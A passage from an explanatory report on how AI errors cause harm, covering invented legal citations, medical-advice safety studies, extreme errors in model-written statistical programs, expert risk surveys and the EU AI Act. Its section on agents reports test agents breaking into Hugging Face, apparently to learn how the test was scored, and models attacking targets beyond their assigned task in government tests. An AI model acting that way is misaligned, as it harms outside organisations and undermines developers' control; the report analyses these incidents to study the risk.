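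These cases show that hallucinations can reach the people who are supposed to catch them. They don't establish that this happens more often than before, since journalists and law firms choose unusual cases.

The harm from lawyers mistaking invented cases in legal databases for real law has so far stayed small. The judge in *Mata* attached an invented decision, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his opinion as an example, and Westlaw and Lexis loaded its text into their databases, with links to other invented cases. The companies removed the text within days, and by June 2026 only one other court had cited the case, in a decision about disciplining a lawyer for the same kind of mistake.

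### Medical advice graded by harm

A patient may take a wrong dose before anyone catches the error, so some medical researchers grade each error by the harm it could do. *First, Do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts made 12,747 assessments of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or changing a drug.

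Depending on the model, up to 22.2% of cases involved advice that could have caused severe harm. About 77% of the errors were omissions, where a model failed to recommend something the patient needed. An omission is usually not a hallucination, since every sentence in the answer can be true and well sourced. A doctor would notice the problem only if she already knew what was missing. A benchmark that counts false claims would miss most of the errors in this study.

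More capable models tended to give safer advice, but the relationship was only moderate. Scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with safety, accounting for roughly two-fifths of the differences in safety between models. A hospital that chose the model with the highest test score could therefore get one that is noticeably less safe than others. The best models were about 10 percentage points safer than general physicians working on the same cases. Combining different models also reduced harm, which supports the idea that models can catch one another's errors when their weaknesses differ.

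This suggests that models make fewer severe errors as they improve, though less reliably than their exam scores rise. However, the study compared 31 models at one time rather than following several generations. It also graded advice before any doctor had acted on it, so it measured potential harm. A doctor would probably reject some of the worst recommendations and might supply some of the missing ones.

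### When a few errors outweigh the rest

Average severity can depend almost entirely on a few extreme failures. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a task from a 2016 statistics competition. Contestants had to write one program, without seeing the data, that would estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 artificial datasets. The organisers had generated the data, so they knew the right answers. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a programming model, 20 times.

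They measured the typical size of each program's errors in standard deviations of the outcome, where an effect of 0.8 is considered large.

| Result | Programs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Extreme errors (3 to 219 billion standard deviations) | 5 |
| Poor, but less extreme | 4 |
| Similar to middle-ranking human entries | 8 |

An ordinary benchmark might report that the model succeeded 40% of the time. That figure would not show that two of its programs were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, an error so large that all others in the table are negligible by comparison. The human experts' entries varied far less, and the best of them beat all of the model's programs.

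The largest errors are easier to notice, however, so they are not necessarily the most dangerous. Anyone who saw an estimate of 219 billion would know it was wrong, just as anyone would notice a program that didn't run. The smallest of the five extreme errors, about 3 standard deviations, is more worrying. It is nearly four times the size of a large effect, but a hurried analyst could mistake it for a striking discovery.

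All eight better programs used an existing software package for the difficult statistics. In the five worst, the model wrote the method itself and made subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the least certain data. A company could avoid much of this risk by requiring tested packages, without waiting for a better model.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the model because the human teams chose which program to submit, whereas Perrett and colleagues counted every attempt the model made. They reply that consistency is part of expertise, which is reasonable if a company plans to use the first answer it gets. They tested only one model on one task, so their results can't show whether extreme errors are becoming more or less common.

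### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can do serious harm without believing or stating anything false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and a US senator opened an inquiry. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

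In these failures, the agents did things nobody had authorised. Grounding answers in sources or improving calibration wouldn't have prevented them, since an agent could be right about every fact and still enter a system it had no permission to use. Opacity matters more here, because developers who can't tell what an agent is trying to do may not stop it in time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this kind of behaviour under controlled conditions. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a serious attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. The environment was simulated, so no real systems were harmed, and the institute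 tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

The newer model's rate was 4.6 times as high. Astra may have tried to exceed its task more often, which would mean its behaviour had got worse. Or it may have tried about as often and succeeded more, which would mean greater capability had made the same behaviour more harmful. Either way, the result supports Redwood Research's argument that a more capable model can do more damage when it acts against its developers' wishes. But the figures don't estimate how often customers will see such behaviour, because the test was designed to look for it and the model ran without its usual filters.

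The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere also differ from a false citation in who gets hurt. A lawyer who files an invented case mostly harms the client, the other side and the court, who are all already involved in the lawsuit. Hugging Face wasn't part of OpenAI's test. The severity of such a failure depends largely on what the agent can reach, so developers can limit the harm by restricting its access, even if they don't make the model more reliable.

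Three or four incidents in one summer are too few to establish a trend. They are also unusually well documented, because the companies investigated and published what they found. A business whose agent deletes the wrong customer records may have no reason to tell anyone. Lists of AI incidents generally miss such failures for the same reason Charlotin's database misses citations nobody checked.

### What experts expect

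When records are this incomplete, people often rely on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymised ratings and reasons.

The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm by late 2030. The top level was "catastrophic", for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies continued their present practices. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons. The five most severe risks also included false information, and competition that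 could lead developers to release error-prone systems.

With practical safeguards in place, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, but all of them stayed above 5%. The experts therefore expected severity to depend a good deal on what people do, as Kapoor and Narayanan would also argue.

These estimates are hard to take literally. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the estimates still seem very high unless most of the experts had the same few disasters in mind. The definition of catastrophe may explain some of this, because it includes both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, and a loss of that size spread over the whole world and five years is far more likely than a million deaths.

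Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. The survey is better evidence of which risks experts consider worst than of how likely any of them is. It also asked about a single period, so it can't show whether experts think harm will grow faster than capability.

The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to these risks, but thought developers and governments were most responsible for addressing them. So the people who can prevent a failure are often not the people it hurts, which is a common reason for legislation.

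### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main transparency duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. People affected by certain high-risk decisions have a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played.

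The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The delay did not cover a simpler duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

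A dosing system sold as a medical device would therefore probably not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until August 2028. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative might not count as high-risk, although a wrong dose would endanger her patient just as much.

The Act doesn't require anyone to understand a model's internal computation. Accurate error rates in a system's instructions would help a hospital decide where to use it, and Kapoor and London favour this kind of evidence. The right to an explanation is harder to satisfy with a language model. A bank could give a rejected applicant a clear, reasonable explanation generated by the model, and both might be unable to tell whether it gave the real reasons for the rejection.
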